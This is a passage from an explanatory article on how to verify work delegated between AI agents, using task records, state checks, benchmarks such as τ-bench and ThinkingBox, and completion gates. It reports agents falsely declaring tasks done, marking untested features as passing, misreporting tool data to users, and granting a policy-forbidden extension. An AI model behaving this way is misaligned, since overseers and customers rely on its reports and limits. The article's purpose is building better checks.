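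Such checks still let through a lot of wrong work. Xu and colleagues counted false accepts (wrong results that passed) and false rejects (correct results that failed), apparently as shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, MAP-V had 71.6% false accepts and solved the other 28.4% of tasks, so its judge seems to have approved every answer. VeriMAP reduced false accepts to 23.0% but had 21.6% false rejects. On Olympiads, however, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the problems wrong and had 55.4% false accepts, so its checks caught very few of the wrong answers.

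The results also depended on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. But Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the news questions alone and 64.6% when it planned for GPT-4o-mini under VeriMAP. Delegating work from a strong model to a weak one can reduce accuracy by more than the checks improve it.

### When the worker sets its own status

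A task record can have a status field without any test behind it. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors exchange work. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent that receives a request can reply with a task and then send updates on its status. The agent processes the task until it pauses or reaches a final state:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent has acknowledged the task or is carrying it out |
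| Input required, authorization required | The task is paused until the agent gets what it needs |
| Completed | The task finished successfully |
| Failed | The task ended with an error |
| Canceled | The task was stopped before completion |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task |

The agent that did the work also sends the "completed" status. Its software may run tests first, but the status doesn't show whether it did. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists a task's contents as an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and artifacts (the outputs), with no acceptance condition. There is also no state for work that the requester has checked and accepted.

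A2A is meant for agents that don't show each other their internal state, so a company that sends its invoices to an outside agent may never see that agent's trace. The company can still keep its own task record, treat "completed" as "submitted", and test the artifacts before changing the status to "accepted". A2A's states are still useful because they let a program distinguish a refusal from a crash, or detect that a worker is waiting for a password, which it couldn't do reliably from a paragraph of text.

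Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a record that includes tests. The harness was for software projects too long for one context window, in which each session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic had found that an agent starting work late in a project would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

To keep later agents from stopping before the work is complete, a first agent turns the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, it listed more than 200. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing the feature, and a field that starts as "passes": false. The steps for the "New Chat" button, for example, are to click it, verify that a new conversation appears, and look for that conversation in the sidebar. Later agents work through the list and can see which features don't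 yet pass.

However, the agent that builds a feature also changes that feature's field to true. It is told to test the feature first and to leave the descriptions and steps alone, but agents often marked features complete without testing them end to end. AI Engineer (2026), an account of a conference talk on the harness, reports that the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. An agent can still damage the file in this format. The first agent rightly writes the acceptance conditions, but the worker still decides whether it has met them. A stricter harness would let only a checker change the field.

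### How errors spread between agents

Kim and colleagues compare how team structure affects errors across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, the broadest comparison of this kind. None of their designs is a fixed chain, but they differ in whether anything checks a worker's output before the system uses it.

| Design | Contact between agents | Trace-level error factor | Tasks solved |
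|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | None; a program joins the outputs | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | Only through an orchestrator, which cross-checks outputs | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra computation results from coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces. It doesn't mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. From the success rates in the table, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

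*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if a job fails whenever any one of *n* agents makes an error, it can fail at most *n* times as often as a single agent. The teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents, so under that condition they could fail at most four times as often, which also rules out the larger reading.

Overall, centralized teams solved almost exactly as many tasks as single agents but used nearly four times as many tokens. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, a centralized team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination. The comparison supports having something check the outputs of separate workers, but it is weak evidence that an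 orchestrator's check makes a team more accurate than one agent.

An orchestrator can even make errors spread faster. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that passes between agents. Early on, the error spreads if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where *β* is the rate at which agents pick up an error from their neighbors, *δ* is the rate at which they drop it, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how densely the agents are connected. In both the model and the observed runs, errors quickly saturated teams built around a central agent and accumulated more slowly in decentralized ones.

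The apparent contradiction with Kim and colleagues arises because the two works measure different things. A central agent that tests what it receives can stop an error in one place, but one that only relays messages passes the error to every worker at once, as when the orchestrator in the invoice example told subagent C that there were 40 invoices in the table. In the model, an acceptance check lowers *β*.

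### Where a chain is enough

The best design for the invoice job may well be a chain. An ordinary program could open each of the 40 files and send them to a model one at a time, so the model couldn't skip three of them. After each call, the program would check that the reply is a number that appears in the file, and repeat the call if it isn't. It could then load the rows into the ledger and calculate the average without a model, using a final call only to word the summary.

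A fixed chain with checks like these works well when the steps are known in advance and a program can test the intermediate results. It is easier to build and debug than a team of agents, and a failed step can run again. Task records are worth the overhead when the number of parts depends on what earlier steps find, when several workers run at once, or when a job outlasts a session and another agent has to take over. A research project or a large software change usually meets at least one of these conditions.

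In Anthropic's application harness, the value of a separate evaluator changed with the model. In one comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, the harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent built a video game maker that looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to input, while the harness produced a playable game. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts of the build.

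Anthropic cites its own earlier advice to "find the simplest solution possible, and only increase complexity when needed". This is a good reason to drop an expensive evaluator when a better model no longer needs it, but a much weaker reason to drop a check that compares 40 file names with 40 rows, which costs almost nothing to run.

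## Checking files, tests and system state

An ordinary program can run many checks without calling a model, such as comparing 40 file names with 40 rows. These checks always give the same answer for the same input, and an agent's confident report that it has finished doesn't affect them. Passing some of these checks is stronger evidence that the task is complete than passing others.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
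|---|---|---|---|
| The output exists | A file name or record number | Something is there | Whether it is empty, wrong or left over from an earlier run |
| It has the required format | The output and a list of required fields | The next program can read it | Whether it is complete or true |
| It is internally consistent | The output and rules such as "the rows add up to the stated total" | Its parts don't contradict one another | Whether all the parts are wrong together |
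| It builds and passes tests | Code, a build script, and tests with expected results | The code works on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and qualities the tests don't measure |
| It agrees with a trusted reference | The output and an independent source | The two match wherever the program compared them | Errors in the reference, and anything it doesn't cover |
| The outside system is in the required state | Read access to the system and a description of that state | The intended change is there | How the agent made the change, and what it told the user |

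The order from weakest to strongest is approximate, because a thorough comparison with source documents can provide stronger evidence than a quick check of one database field.

### The invoices under each check

In the invoice example, subagent A's table had 37 rows or, in the worse variant, 40 rows, three of them invented. Suppose the invented amounts are $1,900, $2,000 and $2,100, all close to the average invoice amount.

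| Check on A's table | 37 rows | 40 rows, three invented |
|---|---|---|
| The file exists | Pass | Pass |
| Every row has a file name and an amount | Pass | Pass |
| The rows add up to the table's own total | Pass | Pass |
| Each of the 40 listed files has one row | Fail | Pass |
| Each amount appears in the file it came from | Pass | Fail |
| The sum matches a control total of $80,000 | Fail ($70,800) | Fail ($76,800) |

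The first three checks use only the table, so they can't detect a missing invoice. The next two together make up the acceptance condition in A's task record, and each rejects only one version of the table. The 37-row table passes the amount lookup because every row in it is correct.

A control total is a sum that someone obtains separately before the work starts, for example from the suppliers' monthly statements. It catches both versions of A's table, as well as the copied subtotal that A's acceptance condition would miss. But it doesn't show which row is wrong, and two errors can cancel out. It should also stay out of A's prompt, since an agent given the $80,000 total can choose three amounts that add up to the missing $9,200.

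Consistency checks are the easiest checks to overrate. Subagent C correctly divided its sum by its count, so a program that only recalculated the average would pass the summary even though both the sum and the average were wrong.

### Tests and a reference: a compiler built by 16 agents

Software has the best-developed checks, because a program can run the output and test the result. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that relied almost entirely on such checks. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

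There was no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and started again in a fresh session. Nobody assigned or reviewed the work, so the agents depended on tests for direction. Carlini wrote that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". A person can ask what a badly written test was meant to check, but these agents kept working to pass the tests as written.

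Carlini therefore spent most of the effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. Some tests came from existing compiler test suites and build scripts for open-source packages, and Carlini wrote others after watching the agents make mistakes. Near the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added continuous integration, which automatically tests each new version of the code, and stricter rules to keep changes from breaking what already worked. A fast option ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognize new failures, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

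The test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failure to fix. The Linux kernel was one huge test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted reference:

1. The test harness compiled a random selection of most kernel files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
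2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share of the files.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, which narrowed down the search.

Different agents could now find and fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, so the agents also had to search for bad combinations. With GCC as a reference, nobody had to write down the correct output for each file. This worked only because the agents were rebuilding something that already existed, and most delegated work has no such reference.

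The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but it was not a drop-in replacement for GCC. Even with every optimization turned on, the code it generated ran less efficiently than GCC's did with none. It also could not produce a small enough version of the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its output exceeded 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it called GCC for that step. A test that only checked whether Linux starts would still pass, so the test would also have to block access to GCC to show whether the new compiler had done the whole job. Carlini warned that it is easy to see passing tests and assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

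### Comparing a system before and after the work

Many delegated tasks change records in a database instead of producing a file to test. For example, an agent might change a booking, issue a refund or add entries to a ledger. A state check reads the database after the run and compares it with what the task required.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to score customer-service agents for a fictional shop and airline. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves the most money if only one is possible. The only correct change to the database is a return of the bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. The agent must also mention two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. It can look up records in any order and use any wording in its messages.

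Such a comparison works only if the task has one correct result. The researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent and checked those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions. If a customer had not specified a payment method, for example, two correct runs could have ended in different states.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended the method to cases in which the user also has to act, such as by turning off airplane mode on a phone. The benchmark's evaluator has several components, which *SpeechGym* (2026), a project that trains voice agents on the same tasks, describes as follows:

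- The evaluator replays a reference set of actions on a fresh copy of the system and compares the resulting database with the agent's.
- It checks that the agent's replies contain the required information.
- It checks that the agent made the required changes with the right tool inputs.
- It checks that the user's device is in the required state.
- It checks statements in ordinary language, such as that the agent confirmed a refund.

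Each task uses some of these components. The evaluator scores each component 0 or 1 and multiplies the scores, so a single failure fails the task. The phone-support tasks use only direct tests of the final state, such as whether the user's service is connected. Before accepting such a task, Barres and colleagues used a program to confirm that the reference solution passed every test and that the task did not count as solved until every step of that solution had run. The same precaution is useful outside benchmarks, because an acceptance condition that already holds before the agent starts can't detect missing work.

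A good state check confirms that the requested change was made and that nothing else changed. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests for both. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) explains that the benchmark's tests check which database tables changed, confirm that existing records are intact, and match new records to the expected ones.

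One AppWorld task asks an agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, but the tests still passed because they matched requests to coworkers by name and the duplicate had the same name as the original. Adding a test that counted the new requests fixed the problem. Agents make this kind of error because they may repeat an action when they can't tell whether the first attempt worked.

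A check of the invoice ledger can have the same weakness. Suppose A's table is correct and a program checks that each of the 40 invoices has a matching ledger entry. This check would pass even if subagent B had loaded the table twice and recorded $160,000 of bills. The program should also confirm that the ledger grew by exactly 40 entries and that no older entry changed.

*LegacyWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents operate older desktop software. In its tasks on dental patient records, the checker compares database snapshots from before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. Across the benchmark, a failed run typically counts as valid only if it left the monitored state unchanged. An orchestrator can use the same check to decide whether a retry is safe.

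Checking system state is easier in a benchmark than in a real workplace because the benchmark controls the starting state and every way it can change. In a company's live ledger, other people may add entries while the agent works, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count those entries as the agent's changes. The checker has to look only at records that belong to the task, or use a log that shows which account made each change. It may also read the system before a delayed change has arrived. The checker itself can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that left the reference solution's changes in the database it was grading.

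### ThinkingBox: successful tool calls, wrong results

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A check of the agent's message alone would pass, and the guest would discover the problem at check-in.

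ThinkingBox gives every run a fresh copy of the company's records, a set of tools, and a simulated user who reveals details only when the agent asks. After the run, it computes a hash of the database, a short code that changes if the contents change, and compares it with the hash of the required state. In the quiet-room task, the booking must contain the preference and the support ticket must be marked solved with the correct resolution. The order of the tool calls doesn't matter. Microsoft warns that a test requiring a fixed order would reject an agent that sensibly opened the ticket first or skipped an unnecessary lookup.

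The benchmark has 507 such workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, banking IT and consulting. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every workflow. The best, GPT-5.4, completed 65.36% of its runs, and the worst, Mistral-Large-3, completed 4.66%. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 91.12% of the workflows but all 20 times on only 25.25%. An orchestrator therefore has to check every run, because one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

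Microsoft sorted the failed runs by their main problem. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error or failed lookup that the agent did not recover from. In 12.1%, a tool call succeeded but made the wrong change. Another 7.9% ended with an incomplete, contradictory or premature response, and in 2.5% the agent looked things up but never tried to make the change.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, gives an example of a wrong change. A customer with an overdue car insurance payment asked for an extension. Customers at that level were allowed two extensions in 12 months, and the agent looked up the history and found that this customer had already had two. It granted a third anyway, marked the ticket as solved and told the customer the new due date. Every tool call succeeded, and the agent accurately reported what it had done, but the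 database comparison failed because the correct result was no extension.

The paper also tests simpler signs of completion. Of the 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 80.88% ended normally after at least one tool call that changed something. After the researchers excluded runs in which the last tool result contained an error, 67.24% of the failures still looked complete. The database comparison found unwanted extra changes in 43.30% of the failures and missing changes in 25.36%.

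These figures imply that an orchestrator should not accept work on such signs alone. There were 121,680 runs, so at most 41,827 succeeded. The strictest of the simple rules would have accepted 53,697 failures. Even if it had also accepted every success, 56% of the accepted runs would have been failures. This share depends on the models, some of which were weak, and would be lower for an agent that rarely fails.

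The problem persists with newer models. In the paper's larger comparison of 18 models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.50%. It passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks but failed every run on 106.

### Evidence for one version only

A check examines the output only as it is when the check runs. If an agent edits the file afterwards, the earlier pass stays in the log but no longer applies to the file. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol's successful runs in the AgentSWE case were not evidence about the program it submitted.

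Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe a way to prevent this at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. Its coding agents don't rely on private messages to hand over work. They read and write shared records on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and each piece of evidence has six fields:

| Field | Example for the invoice table |
|---|---|
| Claim | The table has one correct row per invoice |
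| Artifact | The table file |
| Version | The hash of the file that the program checked |
| Verifier | The comparison program |
| Result | Pass |
| Timestamp | 3:42 p.m. |

A task's rules list the claims that someone has to prove before the task can close. Let *H* be the current version of the work. The task can close only if, for every required claim *q*, there is an evidence record *e* with *e*.claim = *q*, *e*.version = *H* and *e*.result = pass, so a pass for an older version doesn't count.

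In software, the version is a commit, a saved state of the code with its own identifier. If a program passes all its tests at one commit and an agent then changes a single line, the old results can't show that the change is harmless, because the tests never ran on the new code. The closing rule therefore treats the new commit as untested, however small the change. This can waste time on repeated tests, but it avoids guessing which changes matter. The company's system applies the same rule to human approvals, so permission to release one version doesn't extend to the next.

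When an agent asks a server to install a new version of a program, the server may answer with HTTP 200, the standard code for a successful request. This shows only that the server accepted the request. The old program may still be running, or the new one may have crashed on starting. Pang and colleagues report that one of their servers accepted a request before the running program had changed. They now require evidence from the running system, including its identity, its health and a test of behavior that a user would notice if it broke.

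One change illustrates both rules. After installing a new version in the test environment, the release agent confirmed that the intended version was running, had not restarted and responded to requests, that its recent logs contained no blocking errors, and that two end-to-end tests passed. Forty-three minutes later, a review led to a new commit, and the system discarded the approval and evidence for the old commit. A review agent then found that the available test results referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of reusing them.

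The evidence for the method is thin. The study covers 50 records across 26 work items over about two and a half days. Five changes reached the stage at which the system ties approval to a version, and three of those went on to a test release while two stopped. There was no comparison group, and all the authors work for the company. Some of the rules are only written instructions to the agents, which the software doesn't enforce. But there is a reason to tie evidence to a version that doesn't depend on this study, which is that a test result applies only to the version tested.

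### Corrupt success: the right state with broken rules

A state check doesn't show how the agent reached the state. In τ-bench, an agent could break the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced the benchmark.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often it happens. They ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and had a judge model, GPT-5, read the transcripts. The judge looked for six kinds of violation:

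- breaking a policy;
- misstating a policy;
- claiming an action the agent hadn't taken, or taking one without reporting it;
- misreporting data from a tool;
- ignoring the user's wishes;
- leaving a question unanswered.

The researchers called a run a corrupt success if it passed the benchmark but had at least one of these violations. The table shows the success rate before and after they removed such runs.

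| Model | Shop tasks | Airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. The researchers read all 131 airline cases the judge had flagged and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. This suggests the judge raised few false alarms, but doesn't show how many violations it missed.

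In one case relevant to delegation, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the task required the agent to look up the account and leave the database unchanged. The colleague received a false statement that appeared to come from the company's records, and could have paid compensation because of it.

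In another case, an agent moved a passenger to the correct flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. When the passenger's chosen refund method failed, the agent switched to a gift card without asking. The final booking still matched the required state exactly.

The headline range includes very different kinds of violation. In the airline cases, wrong statements about policies or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's, which means many of these agents misinformed a customer without taking a forbidden action. The method also treats every violation as disqualifying, however minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found rule violations in runs with perfect τ²-bench scores, but in 449 of 723 instances the agent messaged the user and called a tool in the same turn, which breaks the benchmark's instructions but is unlikely to harm anyone.

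A database comparison can also reject good work. In one airline task, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer agreed, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The run passed, but it would have failed if the agent had made the booking, because the required end state did not include one.

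A system can enforce some procedures through its tools or record in its database that they were followed. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, while other rules appear only in the written policy. An insurance company could likewise have its billing tool reject a third extension. If a manager has to approve a refund, the system could record each approval, and the state check could require an approval dated before the refund. This doesn't help with rules about what an agent tells people, because those statements leave no trace in the database.

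### Tasks that a program can't check

Some tasks should leave the system unchanged. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the correct end state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing would pass a check of the database. The same is true of questions and lookups. A program can compare the agent's answer with a known one, as LegacyWorld does, but in real use there is usually no known answer to compare it with.

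Other tasks have several acceptable results. Two agents could plan different but equally good trips, and a comparison with one required state would reject at least one of them. Benchmarks with state checks avoid this problem by leaving such tasks out. Li and colleagues say ThinkingBox excludes workflows with several defensible outcomes, so its success rates don't show how agents handle them. A program can still check parts of such a task, such as whether the trip stays within budget and whether the flights exist.

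The hardest reports to check are claims that something is absent. When an agent reviews a billing service and reports no further risks, no database field holds the true number of risks to check the report against. Smyth and colleagues could score their agents' reviews because they had planted the defects themselves. In an ordinary review, a program can confirm which files the agent opened, but not that the agent found every problem in them.

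Messages cause a similar difficulty. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the checks ignore the agent's final message, so an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. A program can't fully check the other 30 tasks. In the quiet-room task, for example, the agent has to say that the room is subject to availability. It could phrase this in many ways, so ThinkingBox uses a language model to check that one point.

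## Who decides that a task is complete

A check has no effect unless the harness acts on the result. A gate is the point in the harness where a task becomes complete only if a checker (the program or model that tests the acceptance condition) has passed it. This takes the decision away from the worker. In Anthropic's harness for long software projects, by contrast, the agent that built a feature also marked it as passing.

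### How a gate works

1. Before the work starts, the user, the orchestrator or a human operator fixes the acceptance condition and a limit on attempts.
2. The worker does the task and submits it. Its completion report triggers a check and has no other effect.
3. A checker that the worker can't edit reads evidence that the worker didn't write, such as the original invoices.
4. The harness records one of three verdicts, which determines the next step.

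| Verdict | Example from the invoice job | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | All 40 files have one correct row | The harness marks the task complete and starts subagent B |
| Rejected | Three files have no row | The harness sends the three file names back to subagent A, if A has attempts left |
| Undetermined | The checker can't open the invoice folder | The harness holds the task and repeats the check, or alerts a person |

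If the attempts run out, the task ends as "unverified" and the next task doesn't start. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, similarly allows a fixed number of rejections at each level of checking. After that, the system abstains and names the level that failed, instead of returning a worse answer. An unverified ending doesn't show that the task was impossible. As *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) points out, a failed check neither permits completion nor proves that recovery is hopeless, so the harness needs a separate rule for giving up.

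Bad work and a broken checker can cause the same failure. If the checker can't parse a file, the worker may have written a bad file, or one of the checker's own files may be damaged. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) attributes the failure to the work if the worker was allowed to write the file, and to the checker otherwise. A missing output therefore counts as unfinished work.

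*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in a multi-agent system that operates desktop software. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate model checks the result with only the original task and read access to the machine. This model has no access to the main agent's messages or plan, and it must look for the result where the task specified. In a calendar task, the agent's downloads folder held a complete file of 14 events, but the gate checked the calendar and found only 8. The main agent has up to three rounds to correct its work. Even so, the gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it couldn't work out the correct values independently.

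### A gate on a live data service

Orzechowski and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a gate, using agents that moved files between storage sites. Each gate is based on a record they call an execution-grounded completion contract, which contains a condition that a program can test, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible for meeting the condition (here always the agent), and a recovery policy. An operator fills in the contract from a template before the agent sees the task.

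A program outside the agent's session then reads the service every three seconds until the deadline. Its readings never enter the agent's context. The verdict is "fulfilled" if a reading taken by the deadline meets the condition, "violated" if no reading does, and "not determined" if the program can't read enough to decide. If the condition becomes true after the deadline, the system can use the late result for recovery, but the first attempt stays on record as "violated".

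The experiments used two tasks, each with a 30-second deadline:

- **Placement:** the agent copies a file to a named site. The number of bytes at that site must match the file's expected size.
- **Deletion:** the agent removes a file from every site. The file's path must be gone, and no site may still hold its data.

Each condition had 56 runs, eight from each of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama-3.3-70B. In another set of placement runs, the 35-second transfer delay made the deadline impossible to meet.

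### Five policies on the same runs

The researchers first let the agents work without a gate, then used the records to compare five policies for accepting a task as complete. In normal placement, 33 of the 56 runs met the condition in time, compared with 40 of 56 in deletion.

| Policy | Evidence it uses | Missed placements accepted (of 23) | Successful placements not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placements accepted (of 56, all missed) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
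|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's statement | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Call and health monitoring | Errors and service alarms | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | The agent's trace and final answer, read by a model | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| State at report time | One reading of the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| State until deadline | Repeated readings up to the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

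The last row is zero by definition because the researchers used that policy to decide which runs had succeeded. The comparison therefore shows how much the other four policies differ from it, but doesn't test whether it is right.

Self-report failed even though the agents usually checked the service first. They had done so at least once before 20 of the 21 false reports on normal placements. In six cases the agent saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway. In five it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer job was submitted successfully, and in four it read the parent folder's total size instead of the file's size. Most of the others involved files that arrived late. An instruction to "check before you finish" would not have helped much, since these agents did check but misread or ignored what they found.

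Monitoring calls and service health did worst when the service was slow, because the delay itself triggered no errors or alarms.

The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, made the opposite error. It accepted none of the 23 missed placements, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful ones. It accepted none of the 56 deletion runs, although 40 had succeeded, and it reached no verdict in 44 of the 56. A gate built on this judge would have stopped almost all false completions but also held up most of the finished work.

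A check that works for one task can fail on another in the same system. A single reading of the service made one error in 56 placement runs but accepted 9 of the 16 missed deletions as complete, possibly because a file's path can disappear while a site still holds its data.

The number of missed tasks also depends on the deadline. In normal placement, four files arrived after the 30-second limit, and 22 would have missed a 20-second limit. The comparisons between the policies came out the same way at every deadline tested from 25 to 40 seconds.

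### Results with the gate enforced

In a second set of runs, the gate controlled whether a task could end as complete. It accepted all 56 normal placement runs and 53 of the 56 with the delay. The other three ended as unverified. It also accepted all 50 deletion runs that the researchers could set up properly. Later readings contradicted none of these acceptances, but with this many runs, the true rate of contradictions could be as high as 3.4% for placement and 7.1% for deletion (the upper ends of the 95% intervals).

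Those later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so they show that the accepted state lasted but not whether the condition matched what a user would want. For example, Placement compares byte counts, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would pass.

The improvement came from further attempts and more time, not from better first attempts. With the gate in its normal placement, 29 of the 56 first attempts failed, compared with 23 of 56 without a gate. All 53 accepted runs with the delay had missed the original deadline, so a user who needed the file within 30 seconds would still count them as failures, and could see from the record that they were late.

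The researchers could measure spending for the two models they paid for directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The gate added 5% to 17% to the model bill. That excludes the cost of running the service and the checker, although the checker used only about a third of one processor core to watch 100 tasks at once.

Orzechowski and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they know the condition. In 56 placement runs, they gave the agent the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and told it to keep checking until it succeeded or ran out of time. They compared these with 56 same-day runs that used the original prompt.

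| | Original prompt | Agent knows the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Transfers never started | 11 | 5 |
| Runs that missed the condition | 23 | 8 |
| Missed runs reported as complete | 23 of 23 | 6 of 8 |

The agents did the work much better, but when they failed they still usually reported success. Telling the worker the condition and checking the result separately are both useful. Sharing the condition is safe here because an agent can't make a file appear at a site just by knowing that it should be there. The control total in the invoice job, by contrast, has to stay hidden from the worker.

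The researchers tested only single agents, on two kinds of task and with one data service. They added one kind of fault, and only to placement. They also wrote the templates for the conditions themselves. In a pilot, a fixed prompt turned all 112 of the study's task descriptions into the correct contracts, but those descriptions also followed a template. Writing a testable condition from an ordinary user's request remains a separate problem.

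### What to do after a failed check

A gate that only rejects work would leave many tasks unfinished, so the harness also has to choose a next step. Orzechowski and colleagues based the choice on whether the agent or the service seemed to be at fault:

| What the records show | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No valid call for the right target in time | Agent | Run the agent again with the correct target |
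| A valid call in time, but the state didn't follow | Service | Wait and read the state again |
| Evidence of both problems | Both | Run the agent again, then wait |
| Too little evidence to tell | Unknown | Escalate and check once more |

Recovery stopped after three cycles or 120 seconds. In normal placement, 16 of the 29 failed first attempts recovered when the agent ran again, and 13 needed only another reading. Always waiting would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal runs, because waiting doesn't help when the agent never made the call. Always rerunning the agent would have restarted it needlessly in 13 normal runs and 39 delayed ones.

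The records don't always show what caused a failure. Among 55 delayed runs with a known cause, 18 contained no valid call by the agent, so they held no evidence about the service. The system correctly attributed the failure to the service in the other 37. In 39 failures without the added delay, its diagnosis matched the researchers' blinded judgment in 28. A wrong diagnosis can waste time, but it can't cause the gate to accept unfinished work, because the state has to pass the same check after every recovery.

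Before repeating an action, the harness should check whether the first attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that checking the external system's state before a retry makes agents more reliable when calls can fail partway through. This would prevent duplicates, such as a second payment request to the same coworker. If the result of the check is unclear, the paper suggests waiting and checking again, asking a person, or stopping safely.

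The content of the rejection also affects how often the agent recovers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that returned each flagged run to an earlier point and let the agent continue. Retrying alone recovered 16% of the failures. Telling the agent to re-check its work recovered 36%, and naming the failed check without revealing the expected values recovered 45%. When the tool itself was broken, a retry returned the same broken result, and the best outcome was to stop quickly.

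Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested repair over longer stretches of work. Ten models each worked through chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the last, and hidden tests checked the code after every request. Without feedback, the models completed an average of 51% of the chains. The average rose to 59% when the researchers sent the message "verification failed" once after each failed request and allowed one repair.

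The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose, by 3 to 9 points, and the repairs took 47 to 294 more model calls per chain. Repeating the bare message had diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. A harness with a limited budget should therefore use a more informative check before it adds more retries.

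### Completion hooks in Claude Code

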